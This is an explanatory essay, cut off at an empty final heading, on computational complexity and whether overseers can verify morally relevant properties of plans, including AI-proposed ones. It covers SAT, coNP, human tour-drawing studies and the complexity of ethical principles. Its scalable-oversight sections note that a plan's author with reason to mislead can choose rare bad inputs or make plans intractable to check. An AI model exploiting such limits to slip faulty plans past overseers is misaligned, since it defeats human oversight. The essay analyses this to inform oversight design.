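# Checking plans for morally important properties that are computationally hard to verify

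## What it means for a property of a plan to be hard to check

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. It bears on whether a person who must approve or reject a plan can tell that the plan is acceptable. Suppose an AI system proposes new operating rules for a town's waterworks, and an engineer has to sign them off. The plan is unacceptable, whatever its other merits, if the rules allow any combination of valve settings that lets untreated river water into the drinking supply. The engineer can see every pipe and valve in the plan but may have no feasible way to work out whether such a combination exists.

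A feature like this is a *value-relevant property*, meaning that it changes how good or permissible a plan or a state of the world is. Many such properties are easy to check. For example, finding the plan's cost only requires adding up a list of prices. The contamination question is different because each extra valve doubles the number of combinations. Three valves allow eight combinations, and three hundred allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

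Computer scientists usually draw the line between feasible and infeasible at polynomial time. An *efficient procedure* is a method whose running time grows at most as a polynomial in the size of what it examines, such as $n^2$ steps rather than $2^n$ for a plan with $n$ valves. The line is rough, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concedes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that an exponential method taking $1.00000001^n$ steps would be much faster in practice than a polynomial one taking $n^{10000}$. He defends the line partly because polynomial methods have mostly turned out to be the usable ones, and partly because an efficient procedure that calls another efficient procedure is still efficient.

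### Finding, confirming, ruling out, counting

Shrink the waterworks to three valves. A and B are river intakes and C is a crossover valve. When C is open, opening A lets untreated water through; when C is shut, opening B does. The proposed rules forbid having A and C open together. The dangerous settings that the rules still allow are exactly the ones that make this formula true, where each letter means "this valve is open":

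(A or not C) and (B or C) and (not A or not C)

The first two conditions together describe contamination, and the third is the rule. A setting that makes the whole formula true is a *satisfying assignment*, and the satisfiability problem (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether one exists.

Finding a satisfying assignment by brute force means trying all eight settings. Two of them work, both with B open and C shut, so the plan is unsafe. Confirming this takes much less effort if a colleague supplies the setting "A shut, B open, C shut", because the engineer only has to check it against three conditions. That setting is a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that lets an efficient procedure confirm an answer. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checked witnesses. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient procedure can answer without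 being given a witness. Everything in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same.

The hardest questions in NP are the *NP-complete* ones: an efficient procedure for any one of them would yield an efficient procedure for everything in NP. Generalised Sudoku is an example, and so is planning a salesman's round trip within a distance budget. SAT joins them once its conditions mention three valves each, a version that goes by the name 3-SAT. (With two valves per condition, as in the toy formula, a fast method exists. The toy shows what the tasks are, not how hard they get.)

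Now the engineer adds a second rule, that B may open only when C is open. The formula gains the condition "(not B or C)", and no setting satisfies it any more. A short argument proves this. If C is open, the first condition requires A to be open and the third forbids it; if C is shut, the second requires B to be open and the new one forbids it. For large formulas, nobody knows how to guarantee a proof of manageable length. The question "is the plan safe under every setting?" belongs to *coNP*, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short, quickly checked witnesses. Here, the witness is a single bad setting. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that some safe plans have no short, quickly checked witness of their safety.

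Checking the length of a route can be far easier than checking that no shorter route exists. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the map data could add up its length, 855,597 units. Proving that no shorter tour existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer. In the meantime, the researchers had a bound, which is often useful when the full answer is out of reach. By June 2003 they had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better route could save at most 69.

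In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson describes the same asymmetry in neural networks. An input that produces a harmful output is a short witness that the network is dangerous. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has conjectured that, in a certain idealised setting, a short witness of safety also exists, but Aaronson is sceptical.

An engineer who can tolerate a small risk needs to know how many assignments satisfy the formula, not just whether any do. The original formula had two out of eight, so the chance of contamination would be one in four if every setting were equally likely. Counting satisfying assignments is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and apparently much harder. It stays hard even for formulas with two valves per condition. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the background in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Leslie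 Valiant showed that computing the permanent, a sum of products over a grid of numbers, is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. Seinosuke Toda later showed that an entire hierarchy of classes above NP reduces to such counting.

Finally, the formula can become a contest between a saboteur and an engineer. The saboteur sets A, the engineer sets B, and then the saboteur sets C. The saboteur wins if the original formula comes out true. The engineer can win by keeping B shut, because the second condition then requires C to be open, and with C open the first and third conditions conflict. With hundreds of alternating moves, deciding who can force a win is typical of *PSPACE*, the class of questions answerable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can limit its memory use by playing out one line of moves, erasing it and reusing the memory for the next.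 PSPACE contains both NP and coNP. The obvious witness for a "yes" is a full strategy with a reply to every possible move, which may be exponentially long.

### Four reasons a feature can escape an overseer

An *overseer* is the person or system that judges an AI's proposal. Computational difficulty is only one reason an overseer can fail, and it is easily blamed for failures that have other causes.

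The plan may omit a relevant fact. If valve B has corroded and no longer shuts, and nobody has recorded this, no amount of computation on the plan will reveal the fault, so someone has to inspect the valve.

The overseer may have all the facts and still face too much computation, as with the waterworks with 300 valves. Only one answer is consistent with the plan's description, but computing it may take more time than anyone has.

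A property may be hard to check because people have no agreed criterion for it. Suppose a plan lowers the water pressure in one district to protect another, and the town disagrees about whether that is fair. *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for work that lacks clear, objective criteria of success. Theorems about checking do not apply to such cases, because they start from a mathematical statement of the property to be checked. Aaronson raises this difficulty about the sentence "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and suggests that formalising it may be most of the problem.

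The maker may also know something the overseer does not. This differs from missing information, because the overseer can hold an object that fully determines the answer and still be unable to work it out, while the maker knows the answer from the object's *provenance*, the record of how it came about. Aaronson gives an example based on RSA, a widely used encryption system. Let $N$ be the product of two large primes, and suppose someone publishes the remainder of $b^x$ on division by $N$ but keeps $x$ secret. If $c$ is some power of $b$, the published number already determines the remainder of $c^x$. Whoever chose $x$ can compute that remainder quickly, but nobody knows a fast way for anyone else to do so. Aaronson uses this as an analogy for trained AI models, in which $x$ corresponds to the training data and the published number to the finished model. Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research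 Center, a theory group in Berkeley, has asked whether a short digest of the training process would be as useful to an examiner as the whole of it.

The cases in the following sections mostly concern computation and the maker's knowledge. Missing facts and disputed criteria matter at least as much in ordinary life, but complexity theory helps little with either.

### Hard on which inputs, and for whom

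Hardness in this sense belongs to families of questions. For any single formula, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, and both are fast. The hard part is having one method that works across the family. *Worst-case hardness* means that every efficient procedure fails on some inputs. *Average-case hardness* is a much stronger claim, that every efficient procedure fails on typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Engineers routinely solve very large SAT formulas from industry, although SAT is NP-complete. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), remarks that P ≠ NP could be true even if solvers work fine on the problems people care about. So the NP-completeness of the contamination question does not show that this particular waterworks is beyond checking. That is less reassuring when the plan's author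 has reason to mislead the overseer, because the author chooses the input and can look for a rare bad one. CeSIA makes a related point about software security, that a verifier has to exclude every hole because an attacker needs only one.

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs, not just on rare ones. Multiplication is the standard candidate. The school method multiplies two $n$-digit numbers in about $n^2$ steps, whereas the number field sieve, for decades the best method of recovering the prime factors, takes roughly $2^{n^{1/3}}$. In November 2026 Google published a new factoring algorithm. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that Aaronson considers it an important theoretical result with no practical use for breaking encryption. One-way functions let the maker of a problem know a solution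 that others can't feasibly find. Someone who picks two large primes, multiplies them and writes the multiplication out as a logical formula knows a satisfying assignment from the start, while everyone else has to factor the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If they do, then P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP might hold without them.

An *oracle* is a source of answers that a procedure can query without computing them, with each query counting as a single step. With an oracle for SAT, the engineer can easily find a dangerous valve setting. The engineer asks whether the original formula has a satisfying assignment (yes), whether it has one with A open (yes), whether it has one with A open and B shut (no, so B must be open), and then whether C can be open as well (no). These four queries produce a dangerous setting, and $n$ valves would need about $n + 1$. Theorists also use oracles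 to model human judgment. Nobody can write down the program by which a person decides that an outcome is good, so the procedure queries an oracle for that judgment instead. Results that rely on an oracle need careful reading because they may fail with a different one. As Gasarch recalls in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), P = NP relative to some oracles and P ≠ NP relative to others, so no proof technique that works regardless of which oracle is available can settle the question.

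### What claims of hardness rest on

Very little of this hardness has been proved. Some problems provably need more than polynomial time, but nobody has shown that any problem in NP does. The best established lower bounds on the size of general Boolean circuits, the networks of logic gates inside computers, are only linear in the input size for comparable natural problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two researchers noticed, inside a long OpenAI paper on another subject, an apparent proof that checking a list for duplicates takes at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates for some positive $a$. This bound is barely more than linear, but it would settle a problem open since the early 1970s. Independent specialists have not yet confirmed the proof.

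A claim that some property is hard to check is therefore nearly always conditional on P ≠ NP or some stronger assumption. Fortnow defended relying on such assumptions in the Computational Complexity post *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He granted that nobody could be fully confident of the stronger ones, but judged that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Since then, one of the post's examples, the unique games conjecture about the difficulty of approximate solutions, has been proved, and another, the strong exponential-time hypothesis, has turned out to be false.

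The second of these matters here because it concerned SAT itself. The ordinary exponential-time hypothesis held that 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, which also refuted the strong version. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the new running time as $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, apart from a polynomial factor, both for deciding whether a formula is satisfiable and for counting its satisfying assignments. This is less than exponential but still far more than any polynomial. The algorithm gives no faster method for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Fortnow also does not expect any version of it to overtake the solvers engineers already use (Computational Complexity, *Another Step Towards Optiland*, 2026). Older texts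 that say SAT requires exponential time therefore need correcting, but the refutation does not change the status of the claim that SAT has no efficient procedure.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The nearest result is that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and it means that no polynomial-size sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. According to Computational Complexity, the result does not carry over to P versus NP because arithmetic circuits of this kind could be much weaker than ordinary computation. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his confidence dropped from 97% to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted, then rose to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. Experts disagree more about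 when a proof might come. Fortnow does not expect to live to see one, "by man or machine", while Aaronson, quoted by Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, now feels that a proof "is not far".

An overseer should not wait for the P versus NP question to be settled. If P equals NP, the algorithms might still be too slow for anyone to run, and P ≠ NP would not by itself make any particular plan hard to check.

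### Overseers weaker than the systems they judge

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer correctly judge the work of a stronger AI. Developers need them because they train and supervise AI systems partly through human evaluation, and the systems increasingly do work that even experts struggle to evaluate. The usual reason for hope is that verification is easier than generation. CeSIA gives the example that reading a football scoreboard is easier than playing football well, and cites the widespread belief that P ≠ NP as support for the general principle.

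That support is weaker than it looks. P ≠ NP would mean that for some questions, finding an answer is harder than confirming it with a witness, meaning evidence that can be checked quickly, but it would not guarantee that the property an overseer cares about has a witness. The statement "This plan contains a dangerous setting" has one, but the statement the engineer has to sign, "This plan contains no dangerous setting", may not. More ambitious schemes, such as debate between two AI systems before a human judge, aim at questions as hard as those in PSPACE, but they require assumptions about the judge.

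Can people recognise value-relevant properties that no efficient procedure can verify? People seem to judge some very complicated things well, but on one view a person is just another efficient procedure, so the answer must be no. If people cannot recognise these properties, what is their approval of an AI's plan worth, and what should they require from the plan's maker before approving it?

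## People solving hard puzzles by eye

The view that a person is just another efficient procedure rests on a short argument:

1. A person's judgments come from a brain, and a brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can simulate such a system, using at most polynomially more steps than the system itself takes.
3. Suppose a person reliably recognises some property, in a time that grows only modestly with the size of the thing examined.
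4. Then a simulation of that person is an efficient procedure for recognising the property.

If the argument is sound, nobody can recognise a property that no efficient procedure can verify.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about simulation. In *Tractable Cognition*, the cognitive scientist van Rooij (2003) discusses two widely accepted theses that support this claim. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) can compute anything that any mechanical process can. The Invariance thesis is that any two reasonable kinds of machine, neural networks included, differ by at most a polynomial amount in the time they need for a problem. Neither thesis is a theorem, and van Rooij describes the Church–Turing thesis as a hypothesis about the world that a new model of computation could in principle refute. She also excludes quantum computers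 from the Invariance thesis. If thinking depended on quantum effects, an ordinary computer might need exponentially longer to simulate a brain. A quantum computer could still do it efficiently, so the argument would hold for quantum procedures.

An hour's work on one plan would not be enough for the third step, because a fast program can store the answers for any finite list of plans.

The conclusion is also limited, because an efficient program could exist without anyone being able to write it. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with a version of this point, which is that finding a program that imitates a person might take exponential resources even if running it did not. A town could then have good reason to keep its engineer even though an undiscovered program would do the same job.

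### Insight that no computer could have

The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the claim about simulation, developing an argument by the philosopher John Lucas. He starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. From this, Penrose argues that a computer reasoning by fixed rules can never see that its rules are consistent. He thinks human mathematicians can, so no computer can simulate them. Aaronson gives the usual replies that mathematicians have been wrong about consistency (the logician Gottlob Frege built a system that turned out to contain a contradiction) and that the theorem puts no limit on a computer that may also make mistakes.

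Aaronson's main reply uses a lookup table. Suppose nobody needs to exchange more than $10^{20}$ bits with another person before deciding that the other is conscious. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length and what the person would say next, and a computer using this table would imitate the person perfectly. The table would not fit inside the observable universe, but it is finite, so the imitation is computable. To maintain that computers cannot simulate brains, Penrose would have to claim that every such program needs exponential time, memory or length. Aaronson notes that Penrose did not make this claim. Aaronson himself sees no compelling evidence for it and little hope of anyone proving it soon.

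Even if Penrose were right that people can see that arithmetic is consistent, this would not help the engineer at the waterworks find a dangerous setting among 300 valves. If people could solve NP-complete problems efficiently, they could also factor enormous numbers, since factoring is in NP, and they plainly can't. Aaronson is not sure that the unaided human mind can do everything in P, which includes testing whether a large number is prime. He allows that humans might be superior at something unrelated to such tasks, such as poetry. But then no efficient procedure could recognise great poetry, because if one could, writing great poetry would be a problem in NP.

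### What evolution might have stored

Another possibility is that computers can simulate brains, but brains start with useful information already built in. In complexity theory, *advice* is a string prepared beforehand, with unlimited effort, that a procedure can consult on every input of a given size. Evolution has had some four billion years to produce advice for the human brain. A person might therefore recognise at a glance properties that no program without such advice could verify in time.

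The argument still holds, because a program with the same advice would be about as fast as the person. But inherited advice explains how such a program could exist without anyone being able to write it. How much it explains depends on how much advice fits in human DNA. Cherniak, in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, puts human DNA at three billion base units, which is about six billion bits. A list of yes-or-no answers of that length would cover every plan with a 32-bit description but not every plan with a 33-bit one, so useful inherited advice would have to be far more compact than a list.

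In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine three theories that appeal to evolution to explain how thinking can be tractable. On these theories, people make the best use of limited mental resources, or have a toolbox of simple rules suited to their surroundings, or have minds made up of many specialised modules. Rich and her co-authors argue that each theory only shifts the difficulty to explaining how evolution could have found the right rules or modules.

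Nobody can yet calculate whether four billion years was a reasonable time for a brain to evolve. Simulated evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and Leslie Valiant has begun a mathematical theory of what can evolve that quickly. Aaronson considers the theory nowhere near ready for that calculation. In any case, natural selection could store advice only on problems that affected survival and reproduction, so it could not have stored valve rules for a waterworks.

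### Drawing short tours

People seem able to solve some hard puzzles by eye, at least in the forms they encounter. Psychologists have closely studied one of these, the travelling salesman problem with straight-line distances. They mark points on a page or screen and ask people to draw the shortest closed tour through all of them. Ten points allow 181,440 different tours, and twenty allow about $6 \times 10^{16}$.

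The first systematic study was *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem* (MacGregor and Ormerod, 1996). In it, 45 people drew tours through 10 points and 20 people drew tours through 20 points, with up to five minutes for each puzzle. The average tour was 3.8% longer than the optimum with 10 points and 6.3% longer with 20, according to *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000). Always moving to the nearest unvisited point produced tours that averaged 6.0% and 11.5% longer than the optimum. People's tours also looked alike. Nearly all joined the outermost points in order around the edge, and only 11 of 455 crossed themselves.

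Dry, Lee and colleagues, in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (2006), went up to 120 points, with 40 people and no time limit. The time people took rose almost in a straight line, by about 1.7 seconds for each extra point, so that a 120-point puzzle took around three and a half minutes. Part of this was mouse work. Five people traced finished tours, and subtracting their times left about 1.1 seconds of thinking per point. The tours got worse as the puzzles grew, then levelled off at about 11% above the optimum once there were more than 70 points. (Dry and colleagues estimated the optimum with a computer search that does not guarantee the best tour, so the true figure could be slightly higher.)

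With growth this slow, efficient procedures can readily match human tour-drawing. MacGregor and colleagues wrote one that behaves in much the same way. It draws an outline through the outermost points, then goes round it, adding each inner point where the detour is smallest. On the ten- and twenty-point puzzles, its tours were close to people's in average length, and its worst tours were generally shorter than the worst human ones.

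The human skill also depends on ordinary distance. Sajedinia, Pizlo and Hélie (2019), in *Investigating the role of the visual system*, gave students maps of 50 cities. With normal distances, their tours were 12.6% too long on average. For another group, half the cities were red and half blue, and any leg between a red city and a blue one counted double. Their tours were 20.7% too long. A group that saw both colours but could ignore them averaged 12.7%, so the colours themselves did no harm. Sajedinia and colleagues think that people solve the normal version with a visual system that evolved in a world of straight-line distances. The effort of remembering the doubled legs may also explain some of the gap. An overseer should not expect the skill to carry over to plans where the quantity to be minimised does not look like distance on a page.

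### Short tours and shortest tours

Drawing a short tour is a different task from recognising that a tour is the shortest, as the long proof for the Swedish tour showed. The people in these experiments did not have to prove anything, and their tours could be a few percent longer than the shortest. A salesman can accept that error because it wastes only a little petrol, but valve rules that block all but one of the dangerous settings are still unsafe.

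Ormerod and Chronicle (1999), in *Global perceptual processing in problem solving*, tested recognition directly by showing students finished tours through ten points and asking whether each was the shortest possible. In their last experiment, with two seconds to answer, students were almost always right about the shortest tours and about tours 45% too long, but did no better than chance on tours about 15% too long. Their success with the shortest tours is weak evidence of recognition, since anyone who said yes to every neat-looking tour would get those right too. An earlier experiment could not distinguish recognizing the shortest tour from accepting a neat-looking one, because half of the tours it counted as shortest were look-alikes that were 2.6% too long on average, and "yes" was scored as correct for them too.

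People also compare tours by cues that can mislead them. In MacGregor (2017), *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours*, 20 volunteers had ten seconds to choose the shorter of two tours through the same points, where the lengths differed by less than 2%. When one of the two crossed itself, they judged it the longer one 66% of the time, although it was nearly always slightly shorter. Uncrossing two lines always shortens a tour, so a crossing does prove that a tour is not the shortest possible. But a tour without crossings may still be far from the shortest, and it can be longer than a tour that has one.

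MacGregor doubts that people could know, without outside help, that they had found the shortest tour in all but the most trivial puzzles. He takes up a suggestion by Sarah Carruthers that people who cannot tell when they have reached a goal must be working on some other task. In the tour experiments, that task might be something like drawing a neat outline.

### Tractable cognition

Many theories of everyday thought imply that people solve NP-hard problems whenever they plan or work out what caused what, yet people do these things quickly and often. Van Rooij's *Tractable Cognition thesis* holds that mental abilities are limited to functions that can be computed tractably, because brains have limited time and memory. On this view, a theory that implies people solve an NP-hard problem in full is wrong, and it gives no reason to believe in special human powers.

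Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham argue that appealing to rules of thumb does not rescue the original theory, and that psychologists should revise their account of what people compute. A rule of thumb that gets some inputs wrong computes a different function from the one the theory describes, as the neat outlines do.

Researchers agree less about what should count as tractable. Many cognitive scientists take it to mean polynomial time. Van Rooij proposes a looser standard, *fixed-parameter tractability*, which requires a procedure that takes at most $f(k) \cdot n^c$ steps. Here $n$ is the size of the input, $c$ is a constant, and $k$ is some feature of the input that may stay small even when $n$ is large. The function $f$ can be exponential. Suppose a waterworks has 300 valves, but checking for contamination becomes easy once the engineer fixes the positions of ten crossover valves. The engineer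 can then do an easy check for each of the $2^{10} = 1024$ arrangements of those ten. With a hundred crossover valves, there would be $2^{100}$ arrangements, far too many to check this way.

Van Rooij applies the idea to a theory that people accept and reject claims so as to satisfy as many of the constraints between them as possible. The general problem is NP-hard, but it is fixed-parameter tractable when few of the constraints are negative, meaning that few pairs of claims conflict. Her later article, *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, argues that insisting on polynomial time could rule out true theories. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a review of experiments on categorisation, language and social reasoning, describes several cases in which the polynomial-time version of the thesis fails and the fixed-parameter version does not. In one case of social reasoning, though, the tasks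 that seemed harder for people were not the ones with higher computational complexity.

Cherniak reached a similar view of the mind by considering how many beliefs it would have to check. He imagined a computer that uses a truth table to test whether a set of beliefs is consistent, taking only as long over each line as light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had been running since the big bang, it would not have finished the table for 138 independent propositions. Better methods than truth tables exist, but Cherniak estimated that a mind holds about three million items of knowledge and skill. He concluded that its methods must be "quick-and-dirty", meaning fast enough to use but sometimes wrong.

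People probably do well on hard problems by staying within the tractable parts of them, and *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) explains everyday competence the same way. Staying within those parts doesn't require a brain. Aaronson gives the example of fitting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. A person sees at once that this is impossible, while large classes of SAT algorithms provably take exponential time to show it. But a program that can count could also show it quickly, and Aaronson argues that defenders of human insight must explain why no efficient program could detect the patterns that people detect. In 2011, he suggested that people might still be better at proving deep theorems and designing faster algorithms, both of which AI systems now do.

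An overseer who relies on plans being tractable to check also has to consider who wrote them, because whoever writes a plan can make it intractable by adding crossover valves.

### When human judgment sets the standard

Some properties may not need verifying, because the human verdict makes them true. A customer who enjoys a salad, for example, cannot be wrong that it is enjoyable to them. Knowledge of one's own experience may be similar, which will matter for minds that run under encryption. The simulation argument still holds, because a simulation of the customer would give the same verdict.

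Someone who can judge any single option instantly may still be unable to find the best one. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, imagines a customer at a salad bar who can tell immediately how any combination of ingredients would taste. Flavours interact, so sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but disgusting together. Thirty ingredients make $2^{30} - 1$ possible salads, just over a billion, and imagining them all at one per second would take about 34 years. If nothing is known in advance about how the flavours interact, the customer has to imagine every salad to be sure of finding the best, because any salad left out might beat all the others. This holds even if P = NP. The customer's verdict on each salad is final, which makes the customer an oracle for taste, much as the human judge is an oracle in formal protocols for debate between AIs.

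Judgments about plans are usually less final than judgments about taste, because people change their minds when they learn more and regard the earlier verdict as a mistake. Some philosophers therefore define the good as what a person would endorse with all the relevant facts, no errors of reasoning and unlimited time to reflect. These views are often called ideal-observer or ideal-adviser theories. The standard is still human because it depends on what the person cares about, but no actual person can apply it in time.

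For example, suppose the waterworks engineer cares only about clean water. With unlimited time, the engineer would try every setting that the rules allow and approve the plan only if none of them let river water through. This ideal verdict answers the contamination question, so a procedure that efficiently predicted it for every plan would solve SAT. If P ≠ NP, no such procedure exists. The engineer's verdict after an hour is a guess at the ideal one, and it can be wrong by the engineer's own standards.

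With 300 valves, the reflection would end after about $2^{300}$ trials, but some other questions have no such limit. Suppose an inspector watches a control program run and calls it safe until it fails. If it never fails, the verdict "safe" is correct from the first day, but watching alone will never show that the verdict is final. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually halts, and deciding whether a program ever fails is at least as hard. No algorithm can therefore compute the inspector's final verdict for every program, even though each day of the inspector's reflection is an ordinary computation.

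One response is to limit the reflection and call a plan good if the person would endorse it after, say, a year of careful study. If a computer can simulate the person's thinking, an efficient procedure can check whether a plan meets this standard. But a plan with a fault too well hidden for a year's study to find would count as good, even if it later poisoned the town. Most people who care about clean water would reject that definition, which suggests that they mean something closer to endorsement after unlimited reflection.

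The unlimited version also has problems. The person's reflection might never reach a stable conclusion, or its outcome might depend on the order in which they heard the arguments. The definition would then give no single answer, and more computation could not supply the missing criterion.

Stenseke finds that most of the problems posed by the main ethical theories are intractable in general, especially when the goal is the best possible answer, and he concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Human beings face the same limits. He suggests that complexity results could help show which problems a follower of a given theory can reasonably be expected to solve. One can accept this and still hold that the ideal verdict determines which plans are good. An engineer who approves a bad plan after doing everything feasible would then have made a mistake but not be to blame for it.

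## Deciding whether an action plan is permissible or a division of goods is wasteful

An engineer who did everything feasible but missed a fault is excused only if finding it really was infeasible. For a few moral standards, researchers have proved something close to infeasibility. They define the standard exactly, so the criterion isn't in dispute, and then show that checking it is at least as hard as a well-known hard problem. Some of these standards apply to plans of action and others to ways of dividing goods.

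### Six principles for judging a plan

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, use the kind of model found in planning software. The model describes a situation by the values of variables, such as whether a lever points left or right. An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which may depend on the circumstances. Some events also happen at fixed times whatever the agent does. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to one that meets the agent's goal. The researchers also give every action and every fact a number, which is negative if it is morally bad, zero if neutral, and positive if good. The value of a final situation is the sum of the numbers for the facts that hold in it.

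The test cases are two versions of the trolley problem. In the classic version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Each survivor counts +1 and each death −1, so pulling the lever yields 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing yields 1 − 5 = −4. In the footbridge version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The outcomes have the same totals as before, but the push itself has a value of −1.

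The six principles lead to different verdicts on these cases and differ in how hard they are to check. In the table, a "harm" is a bad fact that holds at the end of the plan.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever? | Push the man? | Checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions is bad in itself | yes | no | polynomial time |
| Do no harm | skipping some of its actions could not have prevented any of its harms | no | no | coNP-complete |
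| Do no instrumental harm | none of its harms is a means to the goal | yes | no | coNP-complete |
| Double effect | no action is bad, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to it, and the final value is positive | yes | no | coNP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | no situation the agent could have reached has a higher value | yes | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | no other plan could have prevented any of its harms | no | no | PSPACE-complete |

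The coNP-complete and PSPACE-complete questions are the hardest in their classes, in the same sense in which SAT is among the hardest in NP.

Checking whether a plan is permissible under deontology takes little computation here because the modeller has already assigned a number to each action, which the checker only has to look up. The complexity can differ under another model. Stenseke and Balkenius point out in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* that a 2005 analysis found exponential worst-case time for both deontology and consequentialism, whereas the extended 2020 version of the work on plans gives linear time for deontology.

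### Skipping parts of a plan

One way to check a plan for harm is to remove each action in turn and count it as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This test can miss a harm that either of two actions would cause alone. For example, a maintenance plan for the waterworks might open two river valves, either of which would contaminate the supply. Removing one action leaves the other valve open, so the water is still contaminated and neither action counts as a cause.

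Removing the whole plan at once does not work either. Lindner and colleagues consider a plan that ends an existing harm and then brings it back. Skipping both steps leaves the harm in place, but skipping only the second avoids it. They therefore require every harm to persist whichever subset of the actions we skip, and a plan with 300 actions has $2^{300}$ subsets.

If P ≠ NP, no efficient procedure can replace this search in general, because the question can encode any 3-SAT formula. The proof constructs a plan in which each variable in the formula has one action that makes it true. Skipping that action leaves the variable false, so choosing which actions to skip means choosing an assignment. Later actions test the formula's conditions. The plan ends in a harm, and skipping actions can prevent the harm only if the resulting assignment satisfies the formula. The plan is therefore permissible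 exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

A list of actions to skip is a short witness that a plan breaks the do-no-harm principle, since anyone can simulate the plan without those actions and check the result. A plan that keeps to the principle may have no such witness, as with the safety of the waterworks.

To test whether a harm is a means to the goal, Lindner and colleagues leave the actions in place and delete the harmful effect from some of them. If the man on the side track had somehow survived, the five would still be alive, so his death was not a means of saving them. If the man on the footbridge had not landed on the track, the trolley would have hit the five, so his landing there was a means of saving them. The test must also try deleting effects in combination, because when a lamp and a candle both light a room, deleting the light from either one leaves the room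 lit. Deleting every occurrence of an effect can also mislead. If a plan presses a switch twice, removing both presses doesn't change the outcome, but removing one does. This test is the only reason the principle of double effect is hard to check, since its other four conditions can be checked in polynomial time.

### Plans that nobody proposed

In this model, a plan is permissible under utilitarianism only if the agent had no better alternative, so even a one-step plan can be very hard to judge. The proof takes any planning problem and adds two switches, each worth one point, with everything else worth nothing. The agent can flip the free switch at any time but can flip the locked one only after reaching the original problem's goal. The plan "flip the free switch" scores one point, so it is permissible unless the agent could also have reached the goal and flipped the locked switch, for two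 points. Judging this plan therefore also determines whether the original problem has a solution, which is a PSPACE-complete question.

A better alternative need not be a short witness either, because it may take exponentially many steps. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is easy to describe, but with $n$ discs its shortest solution has $2^n - 1$ moves.

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, use ranked values instead of numbers. In their example, a hospital robot is delivering blood and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air-horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. The robot should never do anything dangerous or annoying, and it should arrive without delay. No plan achieves all of this, which the researchers call a *moral conflict*, so the robot follows the ranking. If avoiding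 annoyance ranks above speed, the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, its operators can rank speed higher, and the robot then uses the horn unless it is near the theatre.

Comparing two plans in this model takes polynomial time, because a program can simulate both and check which values each one satisfies. Detecting a moral conflict is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether any plan is better than the one proposed. An overseer could compare the proposed plan with one from another planner, which might expose a poor plan but could not show that no better one exists.

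The difficulty in these PSPACE results comes mostly from planning rather than from ethics. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a moral conflict is almost the same problem as deciding whether any plan reaches an ordinary goal, such as a robot making tea. The results also depend on allowing alternatives of any length. If an overseer compares a plan only with alternatives of about the same length, a better alternative is a short proof that the plan is impermissible, and the complexity drops from PSPACE to coNP. The do-no-harm result is more informative about ethics, because its difficulty comes from working out what the proposed plan itself causes.

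### Whether perfect moral machines are impossible

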